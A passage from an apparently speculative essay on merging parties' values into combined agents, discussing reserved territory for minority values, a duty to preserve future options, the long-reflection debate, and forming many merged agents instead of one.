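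They could instead keep some territory out of the merger. In the earlier example of one unit of resources, an agent with weights of 0.6 and 0.4 and linear values made only *a*. If each party first set aside a tenth of the unit, the result would be 0.9 of *a* and 0.1 of *b*. The stronger party would lose a little, but the weaker one's values would survive, and people could compare the results. The reserve would need people or AI systems that still held those values, and some means of defence. Values that appeared later would have no reserve unless the founders had left some land unassigned.

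A duty to keep options open could help those later values. Without one, a merged agent would still delay an irreversible decision if it expected to learn useful facts, such as where the copper was. But if its utility function gave no weight to people's future values, it would have no reason to keep a forest for people who might come to love forests. The founders would have to include that weight deliberately.

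This duty to preserve options could mean giving up economic growth. Ord and MacAskill have proposed a long reflection, a period in which humanity would stay safe and debate what it valued before doing anything irreversible. Goldstein and Salib object that even 3% annual growth would make an economy more than 350 times larger in 200 years, and that preventing such radical change might require stopping growth. A merged agent with a broad duty might have to forbid almost anything new. A narrower duty, such as always leaving some land undeveloped, would restrict less but would protect only the options the agent's founders had thought of.

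The parties could also form several merged agents instead of one. A million parties have about 500 billion possible pairs, but if they merged into 100 agents, there would be only 4,950. That would save most of the effort of bargaining and still leave separate systems that could trade and that people could compare. The outcome would depend heavily on how the parties grouped themselves. If bodhisattvas made up 1 in 10,000 of the million parties and spread themselves evenly, each merged agent would contain one bodhisattva and 9,999 others, and might ignore the bodhisattva's values entirely. If all 100 bodhisattvas formed their own agent, they would pool their resources and could still trade for the distant galaxies that hardly anyone else wanted.
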